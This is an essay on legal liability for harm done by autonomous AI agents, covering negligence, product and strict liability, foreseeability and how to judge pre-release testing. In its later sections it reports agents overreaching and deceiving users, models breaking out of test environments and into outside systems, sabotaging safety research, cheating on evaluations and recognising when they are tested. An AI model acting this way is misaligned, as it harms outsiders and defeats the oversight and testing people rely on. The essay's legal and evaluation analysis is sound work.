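Whether that is fair depends on how strongly a malfunction suggests carelessness. Ramakrishnan thinks a malfunction is powerful evidence of it, because the developer either missed a serious risk that some precaution would have detected or knew about the risk and released the model anyway. This is less convincing for very rare failures. Suppose careful developers' models handle 900 million conversations and fail catastrophically once in 10 million, which makes 90 failures. Careless developers' models handle 100 million and fail ten times as often, which makes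 100. Only 53% of the failures then come from careless developers. If carelessness merely doubled the failure rate, their share would be 18%. The doctrine therefore works best for failures that ordinary care nearly always prevents.

Ramakrishnan also mentions a stronger version, in which the developer would have to persuade the jury that it took reasonable care. That would turn a negligence claim into something close to a Canadian due-diligence offence. The milder version seems better for now because it spares claimants much of the expense of proving breach without making a careful developer lose whenever the evidence is evenly balanced.

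On either version, doing everything right would have to include making the right decision about whether to release the model. Ramakrishnan argues that a developer can be negligent for releasing a system whose remaining risks are too large, even if nobody knew how to reduce them. He thinks a developer that used this lack of knowledge as a defense would invite punitive damages, which courts award to punish outrageous conduct. A developer therefore needs evidence that the benefits of release justified the failures its tests were likely to miss.

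### Blaming the AI

In California, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute that bars this defence, AB 316, has been in force since January 2026.

AB 316 does not make developers liable without fault. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the blame. The clinic's supplier could not defend itself by saying that the system chose to delete the records, but it could argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen the deletion, or that the clinic ignored a warning. Yao (2026) points out in *Acting with AI* that the statute leaves open how to divide responsibility between developer and user.

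The practical effect may be modest. Ramakrishnan looked for cases in which an AI developer answered a claim about dangerous behaviour by saying nobody could have predicted or prevented it, and found none. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions.

### Defective products

Product liability focuses on the product sold rather than the company's conduct. American law recognises three kinds of defect: a manufacturing flaw in a particular item, an unsafe design, and inadequate warnings. Unforeseen behaviour will usually raise questions of design, because every copy of a model shares the same tendencies. Some courts ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, while others ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm at acceptable cost. The second test is close to negligence, and a developer could use its testing records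 to help show that no better design was available.

It is unclear how far any of this applies to AI. Ramakrishnan notes that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. Product liability also normally requires that someone sold or distributed the product, so it may not help the victims of a model that breaks out of its developer's own test environment, although negligence covers such cases.

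The European Union's new law on defective products, Directive 2024/2853, covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how people can reasonably be expected to use the product and whether it can keep learning after sale. The test does not depend on how careful the developer was, although the developer has a separate defence if the state of scientific knowledge made the defect undiscoverable.

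The directive gives claimants a good deal of help with proof. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.

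If the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant has to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely, and the court then presumes it. The company can rebut all of these presumptions.

The directive's rule on obvious malfunctions resembles Ramakrishnan's proposal but is tougher on developers. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness, and the developer could rebut that inference with evidence of care. Under the directive, the court presumes a defect, and proof that the developer worked carefully does not show that the product was safe.

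The directive lets only individuals claim compensation for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for certain losses of property and data. The patient could claim for the allergic reaction, but the clinic could not claim for its records, because the directive excludes businesses and data used for professional purposes. It also exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

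The directive works through national statutes, which member states must have in place by 9 December 2026. If a country is late, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. A claimant therefore has to check both the national law and the date the product went on sale. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which has none of these presumptions.

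### Treating the AI like an employee

Employers usually have to pay for wrongs that their employees commit at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. Some scholars would extend it to AI, so that a developer or user would pay when a system did something that would be wrongful if a person did it.

The hard part is deciding what counts as the AI's job. An employer usually isn't liable for what an employee does on a venture of their own, which lawyers call a "frolic". Yao retells a *New York Times* story about a man who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. It's easy to argue either that the agent was doing its job badly or that it had gone well beyond that job.

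Another problem with vicarious liability is that it depends on whether the model, rather than the developer, was at fault. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that tells someone a poisonous mushroom is edible because its developer connected it to an unreliable database. The model may have acted reasonably in trusting the database, in which case it committed no wrongful act for the developer to answer for, even though the developer's carelessness caused the poisoning. If vicarious liability replaced negligence, it would sometimes excuse careless developers and hold careful ones liable.

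### Liability without fault

American courts already impose liability without fault for abnormally dangerous activities. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares the most advanced AI systems, known as frontier AI, to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Weil thinks frontier AI is clearly not in common use, since so few organisations can afford the computing power, but he expects more argument about whether the risk is great enough.

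Weil's main objection to negligence is that liability depends only on whether the developer left out a reasonable precaution. If nobody yet knows how to prevent a certain failure, no precaution was missing and the victim gets nothing. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the system can itself be negligent. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan is right that the law allows this argument. But a jury may be much less willing to condemn the release of a model that millions of people use safely, so the gap Weil identifies is real, though smaller than he suggests.

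Weil also proposes punitive damages. Some AI disasters could be too large for any company or insurer to pay for, so the threat of a lawsuit afterwards would deter very little. He would therefore make companies pay extra in smaller cases that came close to disaster. Suppose an incident does $10 million of damage, and the conduct behind it also carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $1 billion, and Weil would use punitive damages to charge the company for such risks. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes the third part of his plan, compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

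A company might respond by preventing small, embarrassing incidents without reducing the larger danger. Weil acknowledges this risk. He would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the risk of the uninsurable one. Care would therefore still matter, because a developer that had already taken those measures should owe less.

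The US Constitution may be a bigger obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that the ratio of punitive damages to compensation should rarely exceed single digits, and the ratio in the example above is 100 to 1. The court later ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, and Weil's near-catastrophes would mostly have threatened such people.

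Critics also object that liability without fault makes developers pay for all the harm they do without rewarding them for all the good. A model that answers questions about safe doses of medicine may help thousands of people for each one who misuses the answer. If the developer pays for every misuse, it will train the model to refuse far too often. Weil replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that governments should subsidise the benefits separately, through grants, tax credits or prizes. But as Ramakrishnan points out, even a heavily subsidised company would save money by making its model refuse the risky questions. To prevent this, a subsidy would have to reward particular answers, which no government is likely to manage. This is a strong objection to making developers liable for every AI harm, but it is weaker for something like designing new pathogens,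 where the public would probably want models to refuse most requests.

Liability without fault could also make developers liable when people misuse their models. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner goes on to steal cryptocurrency. Hardly anyone would hold the developer liable for that. Supporters could limit the rule to abnormally dangerous capabilities, which would exclude teaching. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw the line, since finding flaws in software is useful to both attackers and defenders. He adds that courts usually apply the existing doctrine to people who use dangerous things, such as guns, and not to those who sell them. A legislature could overcome both difficulties by listing the capabilities covered, and the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) offers model legislation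 limited to catastrophes.

Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability could curtail open models, which anyone can download and alter. A developer that gives its model away earns little from each copy but might have to pay for whatever strangers do with it. Supporters could answer that a developer cannot recall or monitor those copies, and that this extra danger is a good reason to hold it liable. But victims may be unable to prove which model an attacker used if it ran on the attacker's own computer. Ramakrishnan argues that liability without fault could therefore push developers towards open release, because courts would not consider whether that choice was reasonable. The rule could discourage harmless open projects while missing some of the dangerous ones.

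Strict liability for ultrahazardous activities may not cover the incidents that have prompted calls to apply it to AI. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, wants courts to apply the doctrine after OpenAI's models broke into other organisations' systems, but concedes that it has traditionally covered injury and property damage rather than data theft or financial loss.

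Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose liability without fault on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to show negligence in testing, release, safeguards or monitoring, which is harder while standards of good practice are still emerging. Calo's prediction seems sound, because judges would have to stretch the doctrine to cover developers as well as users, and the requirement that the activity not be in common use will become harder to meet as powerful models spread. Diligence is therefore likely to remain a defence to most civil claims against American developers unless a legislature decides otherwise.

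### The American cases so far

Claimants have had their biggest success against a carmaker. In 2019 a Tesla using the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system ran through a junction in Florida and killed Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside a parked car. The driver had been reaching for his phone. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury found in August 2025 that the car had a defective design and inadequate warnings. The driver's obvious carelessness reduced Tesla's share of the compensation but did not excuse the company. The jury put a third of the blame on Tesla and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

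*Raine v. OpenAI* is more directly about diligence. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued in California in August 2025. They allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into a week to release GPT-4o before a rival Google model. In its answer, filed that November, OpenAI says that it tested the model thoroughly, including for risks to users' mental health, and that the model passed. A jury would also have to consider whether the tests resembled the long conversations in which the harm allegedly occurred.

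*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned a 14-year-old boy in Florida who killed himself after forming an intense attachment to a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of his mother's claims proceed and treated the Character.AI app as a product for the claims based on its design. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle this case and four related ones, so no jury decided whether the company had taken enough care. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. People with claims against it may recover only part of what they are owed, whichever liability rule applies.

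## Deciding whether the behaviour could have been foreseen

Whether a developer could have foreseen an event depends heavily on how specifically one describes it. Many people who work with agents could have predicted that an agent blocked from its goal would sometimes try forbidden routes, even if nobody could have predicted that a particular agent would use a particular flaw in a particular server on a particular day. A defendant's lawyer will prefer the narrow description and a claimant's lawyer the broad one, so a court needs a reason for choosing between them that doesn't depend on who it would like to win.

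### Choosing a level of description

One way to test a description is to ask what a developer could have done with it before the event. The clinic's loss of its records could go under any of these:

| Description | Was it foreseeable? | What could a developer have done about it? |
|---|---|---|
| The system may cause harm | Always | Nothing in particular, short of not selling it |
| An agent told to free up space may delete files that somebody still needs | Probably | Require approval for large deletions, keep backups, run tests on cluttered drives |
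| This agent will erase this clinic's only copy of its allergy records in March | Never | Stop that one deletion |

Whether a court finds a behaviour foreseeable depends on how broadly it describes that behaviour, since everything is foreseeable under the broadest description and nothing is under the narrowest. A sensible rule is to use the broadest description from which a developer could still identify particular precautions. A court using a broader description would blame developers for risks they could avoid only by staying out of business, while a narrower one would lead it to excuse developers who knew enough to act.

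To apply the rule, a court must decide what kind of harm occurred, what kind of cause produced it, and what a specialist developer knew or could have learned about that cause.

The harm is usually the easiest part to assess. For a regulatory offence, the statute names the prohibited event. In a negligence claim, much may depend on how the developer sold the product. A company that markets an agent to clinics should expect lost records to lead to wrong treatment. If it sold a general office assistant that a clinic happened to buy, it should still have foreseen lost data, but it could argue more plausibly that it had no reason to foresee wrong treatment.

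### The kind of cause

Canadian courts have disagreed about how closely a defendant must have foreseen the cause. In *R. v. MacMillan Bloedel* (2002), fuel leaked from a company's underground pipes into water where fish lived. A microbiological process, quite different from ordinary corrosion, had damaged the pipes. The trial judge accepted that the company honestly believed the pipes were sound, but found the belief unreasonable and convicted. An appeal judge overturned the conviction, and the British Columbia Court of Appeal upheld that decision, relying on the mistake-of-fact branch of the due diligence defence.

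As Keen and colleagues report, the Court of Appeal said that judges should ask whether the company could have foreseen the prohibited act itself. It rejected asking whether pollution in general, or its specific cause, was foreseeable. Yet it then decided for the company because the cause was unforeseeable, and it's hard to see how this differs from asking about the specific cause. Old pipes leak, and the company knew its pipes were ageing, but it won because ageing turned out not to be the cause.

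The Ontario Court of Appeal had taken a broader approach to a workplace accident in *R. v. Rio Algom* (1988), under which a company may have to guard against an accident even if it could not have foreseen exactly how the accident would happen. Alberta's Court of Appeal reasoned similarly in 2013 in a case about XI Technologies and a calf-roping machine. According to a commentary on Mondaq, XI's employees had seen the machine release its calf too early several times, and marks on it showed that a lever moved with great force. They had no proper instructions and kept operating the machine by removing a hook by hand, which the designer had never intended. The court asked whether a reasonable person would have foreseen potential danger, even if not the exact injury.

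The facts explain much of the difference between these results. XI's staff had watched the machine malfunction, while MacMillan Bloedel had no warning about microbes. A developer whose agent had deleted useful files during tests would be in XI's position, even if the developer had never seen an agent delete medical records. A developer would be closer to MacMillan Bloedel's position if nobody had yet documented the cause. For example, a developer whose model misbehaved widely after training on insecure code could fairly claim surprise before researchers reported that effect in 2025, but not in 2026.

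Often, though, the developer won't know the cause. In *R. v. Petro-Canada* (2003), a case about a burst gasoline pipe, the Ontario Court of Appeal held that a company that can't identify the cause must show that it took reasonable care against every foreseeable one. That is a heavy burden for a developer that can't explain its own model. According to another Mondaq article, a company that can prove which factor caused a spill has to discuss only that factor. But a company may hesitate to investigate if doing so could produce evidence that it caused the harm.

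### Rare events and coincidences

An event can be rare and still foreseeable. In 2008, about 1,600 birds died in a waste pond belonging to Syncrude, an oil-sands company, after record snowfall delayed the devices meant to scare them away. According to Keen and colleagues, the judge accepted that the combination of circumstances was unique but still convicted Syncrude, calling the snowfall "rare but not completely unprecedented". AI developers should expect similar treatment, because a failure that is very unlikely for any one user can be almost certain to happen somewhere across all of a model's conversations.

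A company has a better excuse when several failures coincide. At the Sunshine Village ski resort in Alberta, three employees rode a work platform into a terminal building with its ladder raised. OHS Canada reports that there wasn't enough room for the ladder, which broke off and killed one of them. All three knew the procedure. Jones (2011) explains in *Due Diligence in Occupational Health and Safety* that the appeal court quashed the company's conviction because nobody could have foreseen that several conscientious workers would be absent-minded at once.

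People's lapses of attention are mostly independent, but copies of one AI model share the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. If a developer uses three copies of a model to check each other's work and all three miss the same danger, the developer shouldn't be able to call that an unforeseeable coincidence.

### The English position

English courts have decided few cases about harm from AI. To make the law more predictable, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics led by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, issued a legal statement in the summer of 2026 on harms from AI that nobody caused deliberately. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the statement's main conclusion about developers, which is that if an AI system acting autonomously causes harm, its developer or the business using it is highly likely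 to be liable "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Much will depend on what the system can do, how autonomous it is, and how closely someone supervised it or should have.

The word "kind" matters because it means a court considers a category of act rather than the exact act. The rule about precautions suggested above would be one way to decide how wide that category should be, which is still open to argument.

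Read literally, the sentence also gives no defence to a developer that foresaw a danger and took every reasonable precaution against it, although ordinary negligence law does. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the taskforce expects contract and negligence to govern most cases, so the taskforce probably didn't mean to abolish that defence. The statement doesn't bind any court, but judges will probably consult it.

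The taskforce treats misuse differently. A developer is unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses its AI system, unless the system was obviously dangerous or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general the system's purpose, the more extreme the case would have to be for the developer to be liable. The developer of a general-purpose agent therefore faces fairly little risk of liability for criminal misuse, but much more for what the agent does by itself.

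A court can reduce compensation if the injured person was also at fault, for example by ignoring a warning or failing to step in when errors first appeared. The patient in the clinic example did neither, and might also have a strong claim against the clinic. The taskforce thinks that someone with a duty they cannot delegate, such as a hospital's duty to treat patients safely, is likely to be liable for harm caused by AI even if they were not negligent in allowing its use.

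### What the developer could have learned

Foreseeability traditionally rests on what Rane, quoting a 1931 article by the legal scholar Fowler Harper, calls "general experience". Most people know that ladders slip and dogs bite, but they have no comparable experience of AI, and their instincts about other people may mislead them about how it will behave. Rane's example is a self-driving Uber that hit a pedestrian because its software did not account for jaywalking, a mistake hardly any human driver would make.

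In Rane's view, a system's creators are best placed to foresee its harms but currently have the least incentive to look for them. This is the "foreseeability paradox". Looking for dangers costs money and can delay a release, and a memo that records an alarming result could be shown to a jury. If developers were liable only for dangers they knew about, the easiest way to avoid liability would be not to look.

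Courts can remove that advantage by taking into account what a developer could have learned. *R. v. Imperial Oil* (2000) is a strict example. Waste water from a refinery failed a toxicity test because it contained a gasoline additive. Neither the supplier's safety sheet nor any published research indicated that the additive could harm fish, and Imperial Oil tested its waste water more often than its permit required. The British Columbia Court of Appeal still upheld its conviction, because a company of that size, with plenty of experts available and a refinery near sensitive waters, could have discovered the danger with a simple test. One judge dissented, objecting that this amounted to a "standard of perfection".

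The majority's reasoning is fair when a test is easy to run and the danger is obvious to check for. Developers already know that agents take shortcuts, and giving an agent a full drive to see what it deletes takes little effort. The reasoning is much less fair when a failure would appear only after millions of trials, or when testers would have had to guess at a danger nobody had imagined.

Rane would go further and have courts start from two presumptions: that AI behaviour is fundamentally different from human behaviour and harder to predict, and that nobody should use AI where its decisions have a significant chance of harming people. Developers could rebut them with several kinds of evidence:

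- published analyses covering the full scope of the model's behaviour
- independent tests on a representative sample of the ways people actually use the model
- data and code that let outsiders verify those tests
- a review process for any new use of a model that has passed its tests for another

Courts would also ask whether unpredictable behaviour could do serious harm where the system was used, and whether a human could override the system. For example, an agent that can erase medical records without human approval could seriously harm patients, and staff would have little chance to stop it.

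The presumption against using AI wherever it might hurt people seems too broad, since it would apply to medical software and driverless cars even where they are safer than the humans they replace. The presumption of unpredictability could also backfire, because a developer might cite it as proof that nobody could have foreseen what its system did. The list of rebutting evidence is the better part of the proposal, because it rewards developers for looking for problems and most of the evidence would be recorded and dated before anything went wrong.

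### The European defence for undiscoverable defects

European product law deals with the limits of knowledge more directly, by excusing manufacturers who prove that nobody could have discovered the defect. Izquierdo Grau, in *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*, traces the debate behind this rule to thalidomide, a drug sold in Germany from 1957 without clinical trials. Doctors prescribed it to pregnant women for nausea, and about 4,000 babies were born with malformations. A 1976 proposal for a European directive would have made manufacturers liable even for undiscoverable defects. The European Parliament wanted an exemption for such defects, and the 1985 compromise included one but let each member state opt out.

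A manufacturer can't rely on its own ignorance. In a 1997 ruling, Case C-300/95, the European Court of Justice held that the test is objective and based on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. A small company that never reads research on AI safety would therefore be held to the same standard as a leading laboratory. An unpublished result in a rival's files probably wouldn't count, because outsiders could not have obtained it. Izquierdo Grau adds that machine translation and AI have made research more accessible, so it is getting harder to plead ignorance.

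The date at which knowledge is judged also matters. The 2022 proposal for the new directive extended the defence to the period when the product remains within the manufacturer's control, and the final text kept this. A developer that still runs and updates its model may therefore have to keep up with discoveries made after the launch. One that sold a finished copy and lost control of it would have a stronger argument that later discoveries should not count.

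Izquierdo Grau thinks that lawmakers should abolish the defence for AI products, or that courts should read it very narrowly, because otherwise a developer could escape liability by pointing to its system's unpredictability. The worry is reasonable, but a narrow reading may be enough. The defence covers defects that nobody could discover, and failing to predict a particular output is different from being unable to discover a tendency. If published research shows that agents delete things carelessly, a developer can't rely on the defence because nobody could have predicted which file an agent would delete.

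### When a type of misbehaviour becomes common knowledge

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) is probably the best single record of what specialists knew about misbehaving agents by mid-2026. It lists 44 incidents in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR found 18 in its own tests and 24 in public documents, and companies supplied two anonymously. METR scored each incident for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. Overreach includes breaking out of a test environment and exploiting flaws to reach the internet. Twenty-five incidents involved both overreach and deception.

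The incidents come from METR's work on its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior* dates the report to May 2026, two months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Different organisations learn about a type of misbehaviour at different times. Anthropic knew about its own models' incidents before it published them. Its competitors could have learned of them from system cards, the detailed reports it released with its models. A small firm that builds products on other companies' models might reasonably have missed those reports, but it has a weak excuse for missing a public catalogue of such incidents. A clinic may have no reason to read either. So a court should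 ask when someone in the defendant's line of business would have come across the evidence, and whether it was detailed enough for them to test for the same problem. Reports about several companies' models are especially useful because they make it hard for a developer to dismiss the problem as a rival's bad engineering.

On this approach, no leading developer could credibly claim after May 2026 to be surprised that an agent went beyond its permitted bounds to finish a task. A developer would have a better claim to surprise if its agent took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase its tracks from the logs, since no agent did so in any of the 44 cases. Even then, a court might point to the five cases in which the agent's deception could have gone undetected even if the user had looked more closely.

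METR's catalogue might not help the clinic's patient much, because it collects cases in which agents knowingly went too far, and the clinic's agent may have thought it was doing what the clinic wanted. Reports of agents that misjudged which files were important would help the patient more.

The catalogue is also little help in judging how common these incidents are. METR counted more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests but left most of them out, and it warns that companies may have missed or withheld worse cases. Of the 24 incidents from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards. This probably has more to do with Anthropic's willingness to publish than with any special tendency of its models to misbehave. If courts treated disclosure as an admission, they would make Rane's paradox worse.

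METR wants independent researchers to investigate serious incidents, including by searching the training data for similar behaviour. The results would help a court decide whether the developer could have foreseen what happened. If an agent had done much the same thing hundreds of times during training, the developer's own files would have contained a warning, whether or not anyone had read it.

### Hindsight

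Once people know that something happened, they tend to think it was likely all along. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski showed how much this can affect a verdict in their 1995 paper *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*. They asked one group of participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against a river flood. They gave a second group matching evidence, presented as a trial after a flood had damaged someone's property, and asked whether the city had been negligent not to take the precaution. Only 24% of the first group thought the city should take it, but 57% of the second found the city negligent. A third group also judged the case after the flood, with instructions designed to counteract hindsight, but their verdicts were not significantly different from the second group's.

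Other biases also make harm seem more foreseeable. Rane cites research in which people rated a harm as more foreseeable when the victim was vulnerable, such as a child. Some legal theorists, known as legal realists, say that foreseeability is just a label judges apply after deciding who deserves the blame. Judges can easily do this because they are free to choose the level of description.

Canadian judges have often warned against hindsight. In *R. v. Lonkar Well Testing* (2009), a worker suffocated after he dismantled a pressure vessel further than his supervisor had told him to. Jones reports that the appeal court said the law did not require employers to be clairvoyant or to anticipate every possible failure. OHS Insider describes a 2012 Ontario ruling that companies need not have taken every precaution that someone can think of after an accident. These are good principles, but the flood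 experiment suggests that reminding people of them won't be enough to prevent hindsight bias.

Changing what the decision-maker sees, and when, would probably help more. A judge sitting without a jury could hear the evidence about foreseeability before the details of the injury, and decide how to describe the event using only documents written before it. The judge should also ask how many similar warnings turned out to be wrong, because a memo predicting disaster looks much less damning alongside 300 mistaken ones.

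A court could also give an expert the developer's file as it stood on the day of release, without saying what went wrong, and ask which failures they would have worried about. If the failure was careless deletion, for example, and the expert puts that near the top of the list, the developer should have foreseen it. This won't work for famous incidents, because every qualified expert will have read about them. The best substitute then is what other specialists wrote before the event. A developer can also help itself by recording, before each release, which failures it expects and how often. This record could count against the developer if it predicted the harm and did nothing, but the court would not be relying on hindsight.

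## Judging the tests done before use

A developer that writes down the failures it expects has started a testing plan. Whether its testing was good enough depends on what it looked for and how much a test that found no failures could have shown. Courts have barely begun to consider these questions for AI agents, so the steps below follow what leading developers and government testers already do, with some additions for problems they did not foresee.

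### The steps of a testing programme

Testing starts with a list of hazards, or ways the system could cause harm. The clinic's supplier would list deleting files that somebody still needs, and probably also disclosing records to the wrong person. The developer can look for more hazards in published incidents, complaints about earlier versions and its own logs. Beside each hazard, it should write down what test result would stop the release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's latest models, agrees with the company that the models had not reached its higher threshold for biological danger, but asks what score would have reached it. A court should give little weight to a threshold that the developer picked after seeing the results.

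The list should include awkward situations as well as dangerous subjects. In September 2026, Anthropic reviewed four incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. It found that it had never tested its models on an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no permitted solution. Impossible tasks are an obvious addition, since researchers already use them to measure cheating.

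Next, the developer has to find out what the model can do at its best. Testers who use a clumsy prompt, allow one attempt and stop when the model refuses will learn little about what a determined user could get from it. In serious capability tests, testers therefore switch off the safeguards, give the model good tools and allow many attempts. For the most dangerous subjects, developers also bring in specialists. Mowshowitz quotes an exercise from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 in which 13 of 16 participants working on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Yet no team's submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The clinic's supplier can run much simpler tests, and could start by checking whether the agent can reach the archive.

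Developers also have to measure what a model tends to do in ordinary work, because a model that can delete an archive may almost never do so unasked. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) describes one method, developed at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. The researchers had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. Results can differ a lot between models from the same developer, so a good result for an earlier model is weak evidence about a later one. In AISI's tests of Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage at roughly twice the rate of Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 did not appear to show the same behaviour.

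The tests should then cover the system with the tools and permissions it will have in use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that these two products are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. A customer may learn very little from a test of Fable about what Mythos would do on a hacking task. The clinic's supplier can't visit every clinic, but it can test the agent on several cluttered drives, with the permissions that customers usually grant, and warn customers about any settings it hasn't tested.

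Finally, the developer has to repeat the relevant tests after each major change, such as further training, a new tool or wider permissions. METR (2026) evaluated an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 and recorded its observations on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release. Testing this early is sensible because the developer can still fix problems, but if training continues, the developer needs some evidence that the results still hold for the version it sells.

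An overall score can hide the change that matters most. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Mythos 5 behaved about as well in tests as the earlier Opus 4.8, though it sometimes took reckless actions to finish a user's task. In tests Anthropic later built to imitate the break-ins, Mythos 5 acted against outsiders or left its test environment more readily than any other model in the comparison. A developer should therefore look at the results for each hazard as well as the average.

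### Testing before internal use

Testing a model only at release is too late, because the developer's own staff may have been using it for months. Some models are never sold. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that the company kept for internal use. The same report disclosed a case of unmonitored agents with unrestricted access to sensitive resources. One of the models in the September review was also an internal research model, so a system that no customer has used can still harm outsiders.

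A better deadline is when a model first gets access to live systems, real passwords or the internet. The developer can begin in an isolated environment and widen access as the results come in. It can't finish all its testing before then, because supervised use by staff is one of the best ways to find failures nobody thought to test for. But a developer that gave an untested agent unrestricted access to its network shouldn't be excused because it hadn't released the agent yet.

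### The arithmetic of a clean result

Suppose a developer runs a test *n* times and sees no failures. If the runs are independent and each has a probability *p* of failing, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, but can't rule out any lower rate.

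| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a million runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Even after 3,000 clean runs, which may sound very careful, a developer's system could still have a failure rate of about 0.1%. If customers run it a million times a day, that would mean about 1,000 failures a day.

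The developer's lawyer could fairly object that this is the pessimistic end of the range. The 95% level is a scientific convention, whereas civil courts ask what is more likely than not. A system that failed in 0.023% of runs would have an even chance of passing all 3,000 tests, and it would fail about 230 times a day. Both numbers describe failure rates consistent with the clean test record, not the probability that the developer was careless.

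Anthropic reported that some unwanted behaviours appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the Claude Mythos 5.1 responses it monitored. A test of 3,000 responses would have had at most about a one-in-four chance of containing at least one instance of a behaviour that rare.

The rule of three assumes that the runs are independent, which is often untrue in AI testing. If the 3,000 runs consist of 30 prompts repeated 100 times each, and whether the agent fails depends mainly on the prompt, the developer has tested only about 30 situations. The upper bound on the share of situations that cause failures is then nearer 10% than 0.1%. Repetition still helps find failures that happen by chance, but an expert witness should always say how many different situations the tests covered.

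The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use. If the drives used in testing were all tidy and most clinics' drives are messy, a million test runs without a failure may not help predict how the system will behave in a clinic. Some differences between testing and use make a clean result stronger evidence, because testers often choose difficult prompts on purpose, though they can only include difficulties they have thought of.

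Testers also have to notice the failures. AISI used an automated monitor to measure how often models cheated in its evaluations, and warned that the results were lower bounds because the monitor might have missed some attempts. If a monitor catches only half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no detected failures doubles to 6/*n*.

A developer can also produce a clean record by fixing each failure and rerunning the same test until no failures remain. It should fix failures, but the last round may show only that the model has learned to handle those particular prompts, so the developer needs new prompts before applying the rule. It should also disclose the earlier rounds, because a court that sees only the last one will get too favorable an impression.

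No developer can run three million realistic tests for every hazard, so developers have to set priorities. In *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to the US Senate, Arnold (2023) wanted Congress to demand more work in advance where a harm is difficult to control or undo, and rapid detection and repair where it isn't. In the clinic, this would justify much more testing of an agent that can destroy the only copy of a record than of one whose deletions staff can reverse for 30 days. It would also give the supplier a good reason to delay permanent deletion by 30 days, which might be cheaper than the tests.

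### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, is now very common and threatens the whole calculation. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of test runs, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon went further and wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same research.

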